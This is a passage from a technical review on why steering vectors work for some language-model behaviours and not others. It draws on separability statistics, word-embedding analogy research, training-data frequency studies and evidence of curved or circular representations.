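On this scale the numerator of d′ is always 2, so d′ depends only on the spread. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, d′ is 4, and if both distributions are bell-shaped, a cut halfway between the means misclassifies about 2% of the activations. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and the same cut misclassifies 31%.

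Both measures had statistically significant rank correlations with a dataset's steerability, average steering effect and share of anti-steerable examples. The two groups hardly overlapped along the line in the most steerable datasets and overlapped heavily in the least steerable ones. Depending on the prompt type, steering raised the logit difference by an average of 2.12 to 3.15 in the six best datasets, and 9.5% to 22.5% of their examples were anti-steerable. In the six worst datasets, about half of the examples were anti-steerable.

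Differences in steering vector length may explain part of this relationship. Braun found that individual differences have similar lengths across datasets but cancel when they point in different directions, so low agreement produces a short steering vector. The experiments multiplied every vector by the same λ, so datasets with high agreement were also steered more strongly, which alone could produce larger effects. Steering strength is less likely to explain the anti-steerable examples, because changing it mostly changes the size of an effect and not its sign. This makes the correlation with anti-steerable examples more convincing than the correlation with effect size.

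Braun also repeated the analysis with two kinds of trained linear classifier, which separated the groups with little overlap even in many of the datasets where steering worked badly. This is weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour or that a better steering direction existed, because Braun measured the overlap on the same activations used to train the classifiers. There were only 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and with so few points in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, including random ones.

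High agreement can also mislead when it comes from the wording of the prompts. When Braun's training prompts included an instruction, the individual differences were much more parallel. When these prompts left out the answer, ten pairs were enough in most datasets to reach a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the full vector, whereas ordinary prompts usually needed about 100 to reach 0.9. Yet the vectors from prompts with instructions steered no better. The extra agreement probably arose because every positive prompt contained one instruction and every negative prompt the opposite one, so all the differences shared the contrast between those two pieces of text. Directional agreement can rank datasets that use the same kind of prompt, but it can't identify the best kind of prompt.

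### Words and behaviours on one scale

Directional agreement is almost the same statistic as offset concentration. Fournier and colleagues show that, for offsets scaled to length 1, the mean cosine with their average direction is

√( 1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × concentration ).

The 1/N term arises because each offset is part of the average it is compared with. Unrelated offsets therefore score about 0.32 with 10 pairs, 0.14 with 50 and 0.06 with 250, rather than zero.

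Applying the formula to steering means assuming that the activation differences all have the same length, because a steering vector averages them without normalizing them. The assumption is only approximately true, but Braun found that the lengths within each dataset cluster fairly tightly around their mean.

Under the same assumption, directional agreement equals the length of v divided by the length of a typical difference. Braun reports the inverse of this ratio. It was around 2 for the most steerable datasets, which implies an agreement of about 0.5, and above 4 for the least steerable, which implies less than 0.25. The formula then converts each agreement to a concentration, so behaviours and word relations can go in one table. For the word relations, the table lists measured concentrations and the agreement calculated with N = 50. For the behaviours, both columns are calculated from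 Braun's ratios.

| | Concentration | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Inflectional word pairs | 0.295 | 0.56 |
| Most steerable behaviours | about 0.25 | about 0.5 |
| Encyclopedic word pairs | 0.198 | 0.46 |
| Encyclopedic word pairs, shuffled | 0.170 | 0.43 |
| Least steerable behaviours | below 0.06 | below 0.25 |
| Lexicographic word pairs | 0.031 | 0.22 |
| Unrelated offsets | 0 | 0.14 |

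Even the behaviours that steer best have offsets no more parallel than those of good word relations, and the offsets of the worst are about as parallel as those of synonyms and other thesaurus relations. This is a rough comparison because it matches word2vec against one layer of a transformer, and cosines can be higher in one space than in another for reasons unrelated to meaning.

The shuffled encyclopedic pairs have an agreement of 0.43, almost the same as the 0.46 of the true pairs. An agreement of 0.5 for a behaviour is therefore evidence of a direction between two groups, but it doesn't show that the correct pairs have anything more in common. Both agreement figures are also square roots, which makes them larger than the concentrations they come from.

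### The shuffled-pair control for steering

No steering study appears to have recomputed directional agreement after shuffling the pairs. Shuffling can't affect the steering itself, because the vector stays the same, but it would show whether agreement predicts success because of the pairing or only because of the distance between the groups. (Raj's control, which swapped the labels within pairs, is a different test, since that does change the vector.)

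Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, come close without intending to. They built vectors for 38 multiple-choice datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, and tested them at different layers of six models. They compared directional agreement with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) that takes no account of the pairs:

SNR = |v|² / (total variance of the matching activations + total variance of the opposite ones).

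Here total variance means the sum of the variances of all the entries in the vector.

A little algebra connects this ratio to the missing control. If we match the two groups at random, the mean squared length of a difference is |v|² plus the denominator of the SNR. Assuming equal lengths once more, directional agreement on shuffled pairs is therefore about

√( SNR / (1 + SNR) ).

This rises whenever SNR rises, so ranking the datasets by either one should give nearly the same order. The correlation between SNR and steerability is then a rough estimate of how well agreement would predict steerability if the pairs were wrong. The table gives the Spearman correlations over all combinations of dataset and layer.

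| Model | Directional agreement, true pairs | SNR, which ignores the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Knowing the correct pairs improves the prediction by 0.01 to 0.05. When Bhattarai and Alhanai removed differences between layers and pooled the models, the two correlations were 0.71 and 0.72. They name SNR the best predictor overall, which holds for the Pearson correlation in five of the six models but not for the rank correlations shown here. The difference is small by either measure. On multiple-choice questions, steerability seems to depend on how far apart the two groups are relative to their spread, and correct pairing adds almost nothing.

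This differs clearly from word analogies, where an offset without correct pairing leads to some capital but not to Paris. It also means a behaviour can have the same weakness as the encyclopedic relations and still steer well. But these correlations, like Braun's, may partly reflect vector length, because Bhattarai and Alhanai also define steerability as a slope against the multiplier.

Good separation doesn't guarantee that the vector represents the intended behaviour. To find out what SNR detects, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations, each a mixture of one true feature and many overlapping noise features. SNR correlated at 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched the true feature, and hardly at all with how much the features overlapped. But the noise in their description is the same kind in both groups, so it can contaminate the vector only by chance. If there were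 a systematic difference, such as every matching answer being A, the groups would be further apart and the differences more parallel, so SNR, d′ and directional agreement could all rise while the vector got worse.

### A study that found no link

The 50-behaviour study by Bas and Novak seems to contradict all this. They compared the separation between positive and negative examples with the average trait score of the steered text, and found a Pearson correlation of −0.045 and a Spearman correlation of −0.122. Even with only 50 behaviours, that Pearson correlation is compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.25, which excludes correlations like those in the table above.

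But Bas and Novak use "separation" in a different sense, and they describe it in two ways. In one place it is the mean activation difference between positive and negative examples, and in another it is the difference between their trait scores, which a language model assigns to the text. If it is the difference in trait scores, it doesn't measure activations. If it is the activation difference, it isn't divided by the spread, so two tight groups and two overlapping ones can get the same value.

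A vector's length might still have predicted success under Braun's conditions, where the multiplier was fixed and longer vectors pushed harder. Bas and Novak varied the multiplier, which leaves little reason to expect length to correlate with success. If one picks the best multiplier for each behaviour, length does not matter, because doubling v and halving λ gives the same push. If one averages over all the multipliers, a longer vector can help or hurt, because trait scores in their experiments rose with the strength of the push and then fell.

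Their measure of success also differs, because raw trait scores include how much of the trait the model would have shown without steering. A chat model is probably agreeable already, so agreeableness could score well even with a useless vector. GPT-4.1 also used a different scoring guide for each trait, so a 70 for "pirate" may not mean the same as a 70 for "deceptive".

The training examples could also have hidden a real link. Bas and Novak built each vector from five prompts meant to elicit the behaviour and five meant to elicit its opposite or something neutral, with 20 questions for each. These prompts resemble Braun's instruction prompts, which made the differences more parallel without improving steering. If the separation mostly reflects the wording of ten prompts, it is weak evidence about the behaviour.

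The remaining difference is between multiple choice and free text. Hundia and colleagues tested d′ in both formats, with five behaviours and three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They used it to choose which layer to steer, which normally requires steering at every layer and comparing the results. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the improvement from the best of 22 layers, and trying the top three layers achieved 97%. In free text, the top three achieved 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens supplied the activations.

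So the change to free text doesn't by itself remove the link between geometry and success. But Hundia and colleagues compared layers for one behaviour at a time, whereas Bas and Novak compared behaviours with each other, and d′ might predict success well across layers but badly across behaviours. Researchers could test this by computing d′ for the 50 vectors and comparing it with the improvement in trait score at each behaviour's best strength.

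Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer a different explanation of the conflict. A space of d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to each other, so if a model has more concepts than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. In their account, a steering vector has one part that points from the current activation towards the concept and a sideways part that mixes in other concepts. The sideways part can help or hinder, depending on the input. They argue that one can estimate its size from the activations but not whether it will help.

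This may be right about single inputs, but it doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. Overlapping concepts should have affected Braun's multiple-choice datasets too, yet separability predicted success there. Gao and colleagues also treat Bas and Novak's result as evidence against separability, but neither version of their measure captures separability.

The account fits another result from Hundia and colleagues better. They tested whether an activation's position κ on the line between the group means predicts whether steering will succeed on that example. On multiple-choice questions, κ predicted success for datasets with high d′ but not for those with low d′. In free text, its predictions were inconsistent across behaviors, models and choices of token, even though choosing layers by d′ still worked well.

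## Word frequency and training-data frequency

Capitals appear with their countries in text far more often than currencies do, and analogy arithmetic works much better on capitals. This suggests that frequency matters, but that could mean three different things. The first is that a word's frequency distorts its vector, whatever the word means. The second is that rare words have noisy vectors because they appear in few contexts in the training data. The third is that a relation becomes linear only when its pairs appear together often enough.

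In steering, subtracting the average of one group of examples from the average of the other cancels any distortion they share, and adding examples can reduce noise. But if the training data contained too little of a behaviour, no set of examples will supply what is missing.

### Distorted vectors

In *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015) trained a linear classifier to tell frequent words from rare ones using their vectors. They scaled every vector to length 1, so the classifier could use only direction, and varied the boundary between "rare" and "frequent" from 100 to 50,000 occurrences. The classifier beat chance with all six embedding methods they tried. With GloVe it was almost perfect for boundaries up to 1,000 occurrences, although GloVe's equation includes a separate constant for each word that should account for the word's frequency.

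Frequency also affects which words are neighbours. Schnabel and colleagues found that in one of the six sets of vectors, closer neighbours tended to be more common words. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) found that skip-gram, GloVe and FastText tend to give pairs of frequent words more similar vectors than other pairs. The pattern remained after they shuffled the words of the text at random, so it can't come from meaning. In a controlled experiment, changing word frequencies could reverse the sign of measures of gender, ethnic and wealth bias.

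A word's frequency also changes the length of its vector. *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) used invented words that shared a real word's contexts but occurred less often. Their vectors differed in length but pointed in nearly the same direction. This seems to conflict with Schnabel's result, but real words of different frequency also occur in different contexts. The shuffled text suggests that context is not the whole explanation, and the algorithms may also differ.

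The length of a word's vector affects the offsets calculated from it, even though cosine similarity ignores length. In the invented example with Germany at (3, 1, 0) and Berlin at (3, 1, 2), the offset from Germany to Berlin is (0, 0, 2). If Berlin's vector were half as long, the offset would be (−1.5, −0.5, 1), and its cosine similarity to the original offset would be 0.53. Scaling all the vectors to length 1 before subtracting removes this particular problem.

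If distortion caused the analogy failures, correcting it should raise the scores. Mu and Viswanath (2017) found in *All-but-the-Top* that the word vectors in a set share a common part, their mean, whose length is between a sixth and a half of the average length of a word vector. After they subtracted it, the two directions along which the vectors varied most were closely related to word frequency. They removed the mean and the top few directions of variation, three for word2vec and two for GloVe.

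The correction raised accuracy on the Google questions only slightly, from 72.93% to 73.44% with word2vec and from 76.89% to 77.15% with GloVe. It helped GloVe much more on a test of similarity between rare words, where the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.46 to 0.52.

Mu and Viswanath suggest that analogies gain so little because subtraction already does most of the work. If every vector is the common part μ plus something particular to the word, then

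(μ + a*) − (μ + a) = a* − a,

and μ disappears from the offset. A frequency direction cancels in the same way when the two words are about equally common, and only partly when they aren't. An average over the whole Google set could hide larger changes in single categories, but a gain of half a percentage point can't explain gaps of 50 points or more between relations.

A steering vector is also a difference, so the same cancellation applies. In Contrastive Activation Addition, the two prompts in each pair are identical except for the answer letter at the end, where the activations are taken, so word frequency should differ little between the groups.

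Some of the frequency effect also arises too late to affect steering vectors. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) traced the models' preference for common words to a constant vector that they add just before scoring the possible words. In BERT, the activations before that step had an average absolute cosine of only 0.08 with this vector. However, *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) found that the activations of rare words vary less across contexts. This could distort a steering vector if one group of examples used rarer words than the other, which is more likely with free text than with answer letters.

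### Noisy vectors

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that analogies hold mostly for frequent word pairs because their vectors are less noisy. Schnabel and colleagues found some support for the premise about noise when they showed people a word, its two nearest neighbours and an intruder. People found the intruder less reliably when the words were rare with four of the six embedding methods, but rarity made little difference with word2vec.

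Rarity alone can't explain which relations fail. In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) trained word2vec on most of a web corpus of 3 billion tokens and counted how often the words in each Google analogy category occurred. The words in the currency questions typically occurred 3,815 times and those in the larger set of capital questions 4,328 times, yet accuracy was 8.7% for currencies and 49.4% for capitals. The words in the city and state questions were much more frequent, typically occurring 14,226 times, but accuracy was only 14.1%.

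Steering vectors are similarly noisy when they are averaged from too few examples. For each of several subset sizes, Braun built 25 vectors and compared them with the vector from all 500 examples. The less steerable datasets needed more examples before their vectors stabilised.

But the noise is too small to explain why those datasets steer badly. If the individual differences have equal length and an offset concentration of c, the cosine between the average of n of them and the average of an unlimited number is about

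√( nc / (1 + (n − 1)c) ).

With ten examples, this gives 0.88 for a concentration of 0.25, which is typical of the most steerable behaviours, and 0.62 for a concentration of 0.06, which is near the top of the range for the least steerable. With the 250 examples that Braun and colleagues used in their main experiments, even the second figure rises to 0.97. The average is then almost as accurate as it can be, but the behaviour is still hard to steer because the differences being averaged have little in common. A noisy word vector is harder to fix, since only more text containing the word would help.

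### Co-occurrence thresholds in language models

The most direct evidence that frequency makes relations linear comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They took 25 factual relations from Hernandez and colleagues' collection, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive, and dropped one because 74% of its answers were "Antarctica". For each of the remaining 24, they fitted a linear relational embedding (a matrix plus a constant) using eight examples.

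They studied two versions of OLMo, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. OLMo's developers have published its training data in the order it was used, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They used eight of these checkpoints, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. For each one, they could count how often a subject and its object had appeared in the same training sequence up to that point, which meant searching about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms. For GPT-J, they had only the counts for the complete dataset.

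Their main measure of quality was causality, the share of edits made with the map that change the model's answer as intended. For example, they edit the activation for Miles Davis so that the model answers that he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. They preferred causality to faithfulness, the rate at which the map and the model agree, because early checkpoints often predict the same token for every subject, which the map can easily match.

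Causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together, and less strongly with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). The team also looked for the number of co-occurrences above which average causality exceeds 0.9.

| Model | Parameters | Co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
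| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

The larger models needed fewer examples, though three models are too few to establish a trend. The stage of training hardly mattered. Relations that had passed the threshold by the first checkpoint, when the model had seen only about 2% of its training text, were very likely to have a good linear map already. This is evidence against the idea that linear maps appear simply because the model becomes more capable overall.

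Some relations below the thresholds also had good maps, so the thresholds are not strict requirements. The link also doesn't seem to extend to individual facts. Merullo and colleagues trained a separate program to estimate counts from the quality of the linear maps. On OLMo, its estimates of how often an object appeared were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time, but its estimates for particular pairs were hardly better than guessing the average. This may be partly because the pair counts cluster tightly around their average.

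All of this evidence is correlational. The team did not change how often any pair appeared, and relations with frequent pairs also tend to have frequent words and plenty of text on the same subject.

### What happens when the pairs are removed

Chiang and colleagues changed the training data, though for word vectors. For each relation, they deleted every sentence that contained both words of a pair, such as Lisbon and Portugal, and retrained word2vec. In a second version, they replaced each deleted sentence with two new ones, each containing one of the two words, to keep both words about as frequent as before. The table shows the results of this second version for the six semantic categories of the Google set. The counts are typical values in the original corpus.

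| Relation | Word count | Pair count | Original accuracy | Accuracy without the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family (king, queen) | 58,197 | 5,617 | 91.1% | 82.0% |
| Nationalities (Greece, Greek) | 30,076 | 2,238 | 86.4% | 81.7% |
| Well-known capitals | 26,111 | 2,002 | 61.7% | 52.4% |
| Cities and states | 14,226 | 1,121 | 14.1% | 7.7% |
| Capitals, larger set | 4,328 | 434 | 49.4% | 32.7% |
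| Currencies | 3,815 | 52 | 8.7% | 6.9% |

The original accuracies are consistent with a frequency effect, since they follow the pair counts with one exception, cities and states. But ranking the relations by word count gives exactly the same order as ranking them by pair count, so these correlations can't show which count matters. Removing the pairs tests the effect of co-occurrence directly. It lowered average accuracy from 51.9% to 43.9%, so most of the accuracy did not depend on the two words ever sharing a sentence. On the semantic half of BATS, accuracy fell from 18.3% to 16.4%.

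In a stricter test, Chiang and colleagues removed every sentence containing any two words from the relation's vocabulary, so Lisbon could not appear in a sentence with Spain either. With replacement, average accuracy on the Google analogies was still 42.7%. On one BATS category of opposites, such as "before" and "after", accuracy rose from 27.6% to 35.1%.

Accuracy fell most on the larger set of capitals, by about a third. After the team deleted the pairs, for example, the top two answers to "Australia is to Canberra as Spain is to what?" were Barcelona and Valencia, and Madrid came fifth. The vectors still led from a country to one of its cities, but no longer reliably to the capital. Direct co-occurrence seems to help identify the right partner within a group more than it helps create the shared offset.

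The attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues explains why deleting the pairs from their Wikipedia counts did even less harm. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d possible words, and the patterns in the table that represent attributes have a strength of about 2^d. Deleting all the pairs for one attribute disturbs the table by only about the square root of that strength. With 20 attributes, the patterns have a strength of about a million, and the disturbance is about a thousand.

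Chiang's method also removes more information than the one Korchinski and colleagues used. A sentence about Lisbon and Portugal may mention the Tagus or the Portuguese parliament, and deleting the sentence removes those connections too. Korchinski and colleagues deleted only the entries for the pairs themselves, which may be why their analogies degraded less.

### Whether both results can be right

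Merullo and colleagues found that relations whose pairs often appear together have good linear maps. This is compatible with Chiang and colleagues' finding that an offset mostly remains when its pairs never appear together.

Co-occurrence may only correlate with whatever makes a relation linear. Text that often mentions France with Paris probably also contains a lot about France, about Paris and about what capitals are like. This other text could produce the linear structure, as it evidently does in word vectors, and the pair count would still correlate with it. If so, removing only the passages where the pairs appear together from a language model's training data should do little harm to its linear maps.

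Alternatively, the two kinds of linear structure may need different evidence. An offset can succeed by changing a country into a city and relying on similarity to find the right one. A linear relational embedding has to reproduce a particular fact that the model has learned, and some facts may have to be stated in the training text. The model might connect Paris with France from indirect evidence, but it probably can't learn the name of a company's chief executive that way. If so, deleting the pairs would damage the maps for arbitrary facts but not those for predictable ones.

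The second explanation seems more likely for relations between people, companies and other names, because a model can't represent a fact it had no way to learn. For capitals, either could be right. Repeating Chiang's experiment on a small language model, with causality measured before and after, would decide between them. The thresholds for the two kinds of vector aren't directly comparable, because Merullo's team counted co-occurrences within a training sequence and Chiang's team counted them within a sentence.

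A mathematical result that Merullo and colleagues cite also suggests that large counts may not matter in themselves. Jiang and colleagues proved that linear representations arise in language models when certain log-odds match, and that gradient descent, the standard training method, favours such representations even when the log-odds don't match. Matching odds, like the matching probability ratios behind word analogies, is a condition on proportions, and more text makes proportions easier to learn without making them match.

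### When behaviours become steerable

Merullo and colleagues left out non-factual relations because they are hard to count. A language model may associate "pilot" with men, but "pilot" does not lead to the word "man" in the way that "France" leads to "Paris". Behaviours are even harder to count, because no pair of words has co-occurrences that would measure how much sycophancy is in a model's training data. One could count sycophantic passages instead, but that is more like counting a single word than counting how often two words occur together.

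A less direct approach is to track when a behaviour becomes steerable during training, because later checkpoints have been trained on more examples of everything. She, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model, in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*. They briefly trained each checkpoint on dialogue so that it could follow instructions, then tried to steer it towards six emotions and used ChatGPT to rate the results.

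Steering towards anger had no clear effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training. The model could express anger when prompted well before the researchers could steer it to do so. They conclude that expressing an emotion and being steerable towards it are separate abilities, and that steering requires the emotion to become linearly separable in the activations.

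Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, got a very different result for when steering begins. They studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) across 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and found useful vectors within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The vectors may have existed earlier, but the model could not yet write text coherent enough for the team to extract them. Vectors from early checkpoints could also steer the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining.

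The gap between 68% and 0.22% probably has more to do with method than with the difference between emotions and traits. She et al. used the first principal component of the differences, which can miss a direction that all the differences share, whereas Moskvoretskii et al. used the mean difference. She et al. also used a fixed multiplier, while Moskvoretskii et al. scaled theirs to the size of each checkpoint's activations. That size changes a great deal during pretraining, so a fixed multiplier can be too strong at one checkpoint and too weak at another. Moskvoretskii et al.'s later study is therefore better evidence about when a direction first exists. But the two studies also used different models and training data, and only a study that applied both methods to the same checkpoints could show how much each difference matters.

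Both studies found that some behaviours become steerable before others, as a frequency effect would predict. Moskvoretskii and colleagues explain the order by how common and how simple each trait is in the training text. Steering towards evil, which they describe as shallow and ubiquitous online, reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour barely worked by the end of pretraining. The explanation is plausible, but they do not report how often the traits occur, and they combine two causes, frequency and simplicity. Jokes are common on the internet, so humour may become steerable late because it is difficult.

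Post-training also changed how well the vectors worked. Steering towards impoliteness weakened after OLMo 3 was trained on example answers, which are mostly polite. Steering towards evil and sycophancy weakened only at the next stage, when the model was trained on preferences between answers. The mix of behaviours in post-training data may therefore matter too, but each stage changes the training method along with the data, so the method could also explain the weakening.

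### Frequency or knowledge

Frequency might matter only because models know common things better, and this is hard to rule out for factual relations. In the final OLMo 7B model, causality and accuracy differed by only 11 percentage points on average. Rohweder and colleagues found that relations are easier to decode when the answer is already prominent in the subject's activation, which also fits this explanation.

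A model can know a relation well without representing it by one linear map. Stars and their constellations show this best. OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing a few examples, but causality was only 44%. The stars and constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data. Products and the companies that make them showed the same pattern. Two relations out of 24 are thin evidence, but they are the cases where the model knew the relation well even though the pairs were rare, and linearity was low in both, as their frequency would predict.

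A model can also know a behaviour without being steerable towards it. CrystalCoder could express anger long before anger was steerable. In OLMo 3, the share of prompted responses that showed a trait generally rose during pretraining, but the strength of steering did not follow it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) distinguishes two reasons steering can fail. If a model does not represent a concept at all, no steering method can work. If it represents the concept in a form that does not line up with its output, difference-of-means steering has no effect. Greater frequency in the training data could help a model represent a concept without lining up that representation with its output.

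Frequency may also explain little about finished models. If a few thousand examples were enough for a behaviour, as they are for a factual relation, any common behaviour would reach that number very early in a training run of trillions of tokens. Yet in Tan and colleagues' experiments, short-sighted planning steered badly despite being common in human writing, while willingness to accept a new goal steered well, although few people write about having their goals replaced. We would expect the reverse if frequency alone determined how well a behaviour steers. However, nobody counted how often either behaviour appears, and a model might build the second from something common, such as agreeing to a request.

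Frequency more plausibly explains how easily a behaviour can be steered when the behaviour comes mainly from post-training. Chatbot-style refusal is common in post-training data and is easy to steer. But refusals also have standard openings, which would make them easy to steer even if they were rare.

### Testing frequency directly

Neither She's team nor Moskvoretskii's changed how often a behaviour appeared in the training data. A direct test has to do that, and it can borrow its design from Chiang and colleagues. Researchers would train several copies of a small model on the same text, varying only the number of passages that show one behaviour, such as flattery. They would replace the missing passages with others on the same topics to keep the amount of text and its subject matter constant. In a second set of models, they could vary the behaviour's frequency only in the data used after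 pretraining.

Researchers would then build a steering vector for each copy from the same questions and adjust its strength to the size of that copy's activations. They would have to measure both steerability and how well each copy can flatter when prompted. If copies that flatter equally well when prompted still differ in steerability, frequency has an effect beyond how well the model knows the behaviour. If the difference disappears, frequency is only a proxy for that knowledge.

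For a behaviour, the closest equivalent of a pair count might be the number of similar situations in which the training text shows both responses, such as a flattering and a candid review of the same poem. The experiment could also vary this number while keeping the total amounts of flattery and candour fixed. Chiang's results suggest that the number would matter little, because word vectors kept most of their offsets even when the two words never appeared together in the training text. Pairing matters even less for a steering vector, which depends only on the averages of the two groups.

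## Concepts that are curved, many-dimensional or dependent on context

When a failure comes from a flawed test, a loose group or low frequency, the behaviour may still have a direction that the experimenter didn't find. The remaining explanation is that the behaviour is nonlinear and has no such direction. Braun takes this view when he calls the limits of steering vectors a diagnostic for where the linear representation hypothesis fails. But researchers use "nonlinear" for at least four different problems, and adding a single vector has a different effect in each.

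### Four problems called nonlinearity

A concept may need more than one dimension. Suppose the four seasons lie on a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The steps from each season to the next are (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), which average to (0, 0). The same happens on any closed loop, because the steps lead back to the start. So no single steering vector can represent "the next season". But the relation is simply a 90-degree rotation, which a matrix can perform, so a linear relational embedding can represent it.

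When concepts lie on a circle, as the seasons do here, no single vector moves each one to the next, but a vector can still move the others towards a chosen one. For spring, this vector is its position minus the average of the other three, which is (1.33, 0). Adding it to any other season gives a point with a higher cosine similarity to spring than to the rest.

A concept may also lie on a curve, so that a straight line between two of its values leaves the region where real activations occur. Suppose casual text is at (−1, 0), neutral text at (0, 1) and formal text at (1, 0), along a semicircle. The vector from casual to formal is (2, 0), and adding all of it to casual text gives formal text. Adding half of it gives (0, 0) instead of neutral text, and adding all of it to neutral text gives (2, 1). Both points are off the curve. Adding a vector is therefore least reliable on a curve for partial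 steps, large multipliers and inputs that start somewhere unusual.

In the third case, the direction depends on the context. Suppose (1, 0) makes a model more sycophantic on one kind of prompt and (−1, 0) does so on another. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the average direction is zero. If three-quarters of the prompts are of the first kind, the average is (0.5, 0), which increases sycophancy on those prompts and reduces it on the others.

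Finally, one label may cover several behaviours. Suppose half of the questions in a dataset about short-sighted planning concern money and have an activation difference of (3, 0), while the other half concern health and have a difference of (−1, 1). The average difference, used as the steering vector, is (1, 0.5). If the effect on each question is the dot product of this vector with the question's own difference, it is +3 for money and −0.5 for health. Half of the examples are therefore anti-steerable, even though each behaviour has a direction that works for it.

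A label that is too broad and a direction that depends on context look alike in a set of activation differences. Both lower directional agreement, and both could produce two clusters of effects like those Tan's team saw for myopia. Splitting the dataset fixes the broad label, but a context-dependent direction needs either a method that adapts to each prompt or a better description of the concept.

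### Representations that are not single directions

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They found these circles by using sparse autoencoders to split activations into features, then grouping similar features together.

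Their definition leaves out concepts that only happen to occupy two dimensions. A feature counts as irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into two statistically independent parts, or into two parts that never occur together. They give latitude and longitude as an example of a feature that could be split. A position on a circle can't be split, because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other.

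To find out whether models use these circles, the researchers asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions. The researchers then moved the activation at the word "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in that activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers of Llama and Mistral, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

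A circle still lies in a flat plane, and Engels and colleagues accept that it is linear in that sense. Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a stricter counterexample, described in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). They trained small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks stored the symbol at each position at a different scale, much as the digits in 352 count hundreds, tens and units. The vector that changes one symbol into another has the same direction at every position but a different length, so a vector of fixed length is right for only one position.

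The researchers tested this by editing single symbols in the network's memory and checking whether it then repeated the altered sequence. In networks whose memory held 48 or 64 numbers, edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position never worked, while edits based on scale worked 83% and 87% of the time, respectively. With 1,024 numbers, the linear edits always worked. The networks seem to have used scale when they lacked room for separate directions. This refutes the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, but such small networks are weak evidence about how a chatbot represents refusal.

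### Straight and curved paths

If a concept lies on a curve, steering along the curve should work better than steering in a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays, months, letters and ages. They gave the model questions such as which day is four days after Monday, averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

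The model's preferred answer changed in order along the curve, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, the preferred answer jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day near the middle. The table shows how much the output probabilities differed from those the model produces without steering, summed over the whole path, so lower values mean more natural output.

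| Concept | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The team also worked backwards, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found matched the curved path with an R² of 0.77 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

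The straight and curved paths end at the same point, however, so straight steering reaches Thursday just as well. The curve matters when someone wants an intermediate value, such as an age between 36 and 91, or when the multiplier covers only part of the path. The study also used a separate vector for each pair of start and end points, whereas a steering vector for a behaviour has to work from every starting point. It tested only ordered concepts, not behaviours such as sycophancy.

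Even the points between weekdays on the curve may not represent anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the steering at layer 2, before most of the network had run. The output changed in steps, staying nearly constant near each day and changing quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. The smooth changes that Wurgaft and colleagues saw appeared only with steering close to the output.

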